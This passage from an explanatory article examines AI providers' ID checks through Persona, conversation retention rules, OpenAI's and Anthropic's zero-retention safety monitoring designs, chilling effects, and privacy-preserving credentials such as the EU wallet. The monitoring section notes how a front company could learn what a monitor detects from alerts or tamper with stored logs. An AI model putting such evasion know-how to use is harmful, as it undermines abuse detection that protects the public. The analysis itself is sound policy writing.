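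The server's name, "onyx", also led some people to infer a connection with the US immigration agency ICE, because it resembled the name of a surveillance product ICE had used. Harris said the engineer had named the server after a Pokémon. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied any relationship with ICE and told Gioino that the 269 checks were options and that not every customer uses all of them.

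No source reports that anyone stole IDs from Persona in this incident, though some coverage made it sound worse. The Next Web, for example, described it as "Persona data" found on a government-authorised server. Many users did learn from the incident that a company may buy far more from Persona than a comparison of two faces. OpenAI and Anthropic could address much of the resulting suspicion by publishing which checks they have turned on.

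### Complaints and measured effects

When Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. The complaints grew in June, when Anthropic announced a privacy policy that covered ID images, selfies and face templates. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to consumer accounts.

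Many objections concerned Persona's ownership. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer replied that Thiel is not on its board and has no role in its decisions, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Discord had already stopped using Persona after a trial of less than a month. It had announced that face scans would never leave a user's device, but according to an archived help page, Persona might store some British users' information for up to seven days.

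Anthropic answered that the policy would affect only a "small subset of users", but Claude has tens of millions of monthly users. If it had 50 million and Anthropic asked 1% of them for ID, Persona would receive half a million documents, about seven times the number of users in Discord's estimate.

None of this shows how many people refused to verify or left. Biometric Update's claim that Claude's community was "overwhelmingly" against the policy comes from an AI-written summary of a Reddit thread. Anthropic's policy announcements and the press reports on them contain no figures for cancellations or abandoned checks. Anthropic could easily publish these figures, since it knows how many people it asks to verify, how many finish and how many are still customers a month later.

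Researchers have better measurements of how users respond to age checks on pornography sites, which several US states now require. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in those states with searches elsewhere. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

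The first figure reflects more than reluctance to show ID, because Pornhub, the complying site, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. People are also likely to be more embarrassed about showing ID for pornography than for AI help with a spreadsheet. But the shift towards a site that didn't check ages is relevant to AI, because reluctant users can also switch to a rival or an open-weight model.

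### Monitoring without keeping conversations

A provider can keep a risk history after deleting the text behind it, but it can't find a pattern across requests that it never stored or processed together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or about what security tools can detect.

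Many banks, hospitals and law firms had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic applied the 30-day retention rule for its most capable models even to these customers. They could keep zero retention only on older models.

Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

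Anthropic still lost some business because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would be unpopular and could pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

OpenAI chose not to follow, and on 19 August it described an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls, or stores them with OpenAI in encrypted form and keeps the key. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across the conversations. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff never see the text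 unless the customer shares it, for example to support an appeal. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

Anthropic announced something similar in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a design developed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The design was still not generally available in early December. Until it is, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

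| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations stay | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's key | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who looks for patterns | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who receives a flag | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer |
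| Who reads the conversation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

Both designs suit an honest company with a dishonest employee or a stolen login, because its own security team can investigate and already knows which work is authorised. They are much weaker if the customer itself is the abuser. A front company would receive a warning about its own attack and could use it to learn what the monitor detects. Anthropic's other safeguards, including filters on live requests, still apply, but its announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would detect a customer that altered the stored logs.

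OpenAI's version has a different weakness. If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, it has to decide whether to act on a flag whose accuracy it can't check. When abuse is rare, most flags may be false. An innocent customer can correct the mistake by handing over the conversation, but doing so gives up the privacy it paid for.

OpenAI's promise is also conditional. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI may withdraw zero retention on particular models from a particular customer, with written notice. It would then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may also keep flagged text and have people read it. These exceptions are reasonable for a suspected attack, but a hospital choosing a model can't assume that zero retention is permanent.

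Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program retains members' conversations for thirty days. There is a good argument for this rule, since approved members get help that could do serious damage in the wrong hands. But the conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a testing firm's retained records could be more useful to a thief than its staff's passports. An organisation that may use the Fable or Mythos models without retention is exempt from the rule when it uses the programme internally.

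Ordinary consumers have neither option. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations before the June rule. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company may also use a flagged conversation to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training, so a wrongly flagged user can lose privacy even if they keep their access.

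### Do people ask less when someone may be watching?

Records can also do harm even when nobody steals or misuses them, because people may avoid asking about sensitive subjects. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Much of the evidence dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Combined monthly views had been rising and stood at about 3 million just before the revelations. Within two months they fell by more than a quarter, to about 2.2 million, and 14 months later they were still below 2.5 million. Reading these articles is lawful, and most of the people who stopped were surely not terrorists.

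News events also affect how many people read about terrorism, and may have raised the figure before June. Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects to allow for general changes in traffic, but he couldn't tell why any individual reader stayed away.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found a smaller change in Google data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They asked people to rate how sensitive each search term was. Searches fell most for terms that people would want to hide from both the government and their friends, and part of the fall was in searches about health. Someone who avoids looking up a symptom may delay seeing a doctor, and figures on bans and appeals would not include that harm.

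Both studies concern secret monitoring by a government, while users know when they show ID to an AI company. ID checks could deter people less than that monitoring did, because a company can't arrest anyone. They could also deter people more, because people tell a chatbot far more than they type into a search box, and showing a passport links it to their name. If a provider verified all its users, and 100 million of them each asked an average of ten sensitive but harmless questions a year, even a 5% fall would mean 50 million fewer of those questions a year.

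A provider could test whether ID checks discourage people from raising sensitive subjects by asking a random group of users for ID and comparing how often they and other users mention subjects such as illness, debt or sexuality. It would need an automated system that counted the subjects without keeping the text, because storing the conversations would further reduce users' privacy.

### Proving one fact without showing a passport

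A provider rarely needs to know everything on a passport. To enforce an age limit, it only needs to know whether the user is old enough. Anthropic already offers a less intrusive check to adults whose accounts it disabled because it thought they were children. Instead of showing a document, they can take a selfie, from which another company, Yoti, estimates their age. This works well for a 50-year-old but less well for a 19-year-old, who may still need to show an ID.

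A person can answer such questions more precisely with a digital credential. A government or another trusted issuer checks the person's documents once, then puts a signed file on their phone. The file contains separate facts, such as nationality, date of birth and being over 18. When a service needs to check age, selective disclosure lets the person share only the fact that they are over 18, with the issuer's signature as proof.

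A signed "over 18" credential on a phone hides the user's name but may still make them traceable. If the phone shows the same signature every time, two services that compare records can tell they have the same customer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to prove that the phone holds a valid signature without showing the signature itself. Each proof looks different, so even the issuer can't connect one to a person.

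Complete unlinkability would be useless for enforcing bans, because every visitor would look new. The solution is a pseudonym that stays the same within one service. The issuer places a secret number, s, in the credential, and the phone computes

pseudonym = f(s, name of the service)

where f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. It always gives the same result for OpenAI and a different one for Anthropic. The phone also proves that it used the number the issuer signed, so the user can't invent another. OpenAI could attach a risk history or a ban to the pseudonym without learning whose it was, and neither company could match its users with the other's.

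*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a modern form of Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, designed for an internet full of AI systems. The proposal has two main requirements. An issuer must give each eligible person only one credential, and a person's activity must stay unlinkable even if issuers and services collude. A service would learn only that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't already have one there.

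In principle, such a credential could make new accounts as hard to obtain as a passport check does, while leaving much less for a thief to steal. Several practical problems remain.

Replacing lost secret numbers can let banned users return. Anyone who gets a new number after losing a phone also gets a new pseudonym, and a banned user can falsely claim a loss. An issuer that allowed one replacement a year would in effect allow one new account a year. It could restore the old number instead, but it would then have to keep a copy or be able to compute the number again, which would make it a target for attackers.

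Dual nationals and state agents could also get several credentials, just as they can get several passports.

People can also rent out credentials. Lending a passport is risky because it carries the lender's name, but someone who lends an anonymous credential risks little more than losing their own access to that service. People who never use AI might rent theirs out for a few dollars, which would bring the price of a new identity back down.

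The greatest limitation is that nobody can trace a serious offender from a pseudonym. If ChatGPT had required such a credential from everyone, OpenAI would probably have recognised the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account at once, if she had used her own credential. But the credential could not have given the police her name. A provider also can't check a pseudonym against a sanctions list, or warn other providers about a dangerous user when each of them knows that person by a different pseudonym.

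Designers can make users traceable by attaching each user's name in encrypted form and dividing the key between, for example, a court and an independent body. Both would have to agree before anyone could read the name. This protects users from a company that wants to identify them on its own, but they still have to trust the keyholders and any future government that gains power over the keyholders.

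### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The European Union is building a version of this technology for the public. A 2024 regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer residents a free Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials. The wallet is voluntary and supports selective disclosure, and services may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user. In early December 2026, the deadline had not passed, so an AI provider could not rely on its European customers having a wallet.

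The wallet also falls short of the full design. In 2024, a group of cryptographers warned that its planned signatures would let services and issuers link a person's activities, and urged the EU to use anonymous credentials instead. Giving each wallet a batch of single-use credentials makes linking harder for services that compare records, but an issuer that cooperates with them can still recognise its own signatures. The wallet also offers pseudonyms, which let people log in without a name. These follow the standard behind passkeys, which allows a person to create more than one for the same service, so they don't stop a banned user from returning.

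AI companies would also have to accept the wallet. The regulation requires very large online platforms to accept it if they require a login and the user asks to use it. The EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform, and that designation doesn't carry this duty. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to drop their rule against digital IDs, which makes users photograph a physical document and reveal everything printed on it.

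| Method | What the provider learns | Can it recognise a banned user? | Can it name a serious offender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a passport | Everything on the page | Usually, if it keeps a record | Yes, unless the passport is false or borrowed |
| Proof of one fact | Only that fact | No | No |
| EU wallet pseudonym | That the same user has returned | No, the user can create another | No |
| Personhood credential | That this is one real person | Yes, unless they get or rent another credential | No |
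| Personhood credential with an encrypted name | The same, until the keyholders agree to reveal the name | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, if the keyholders agree |
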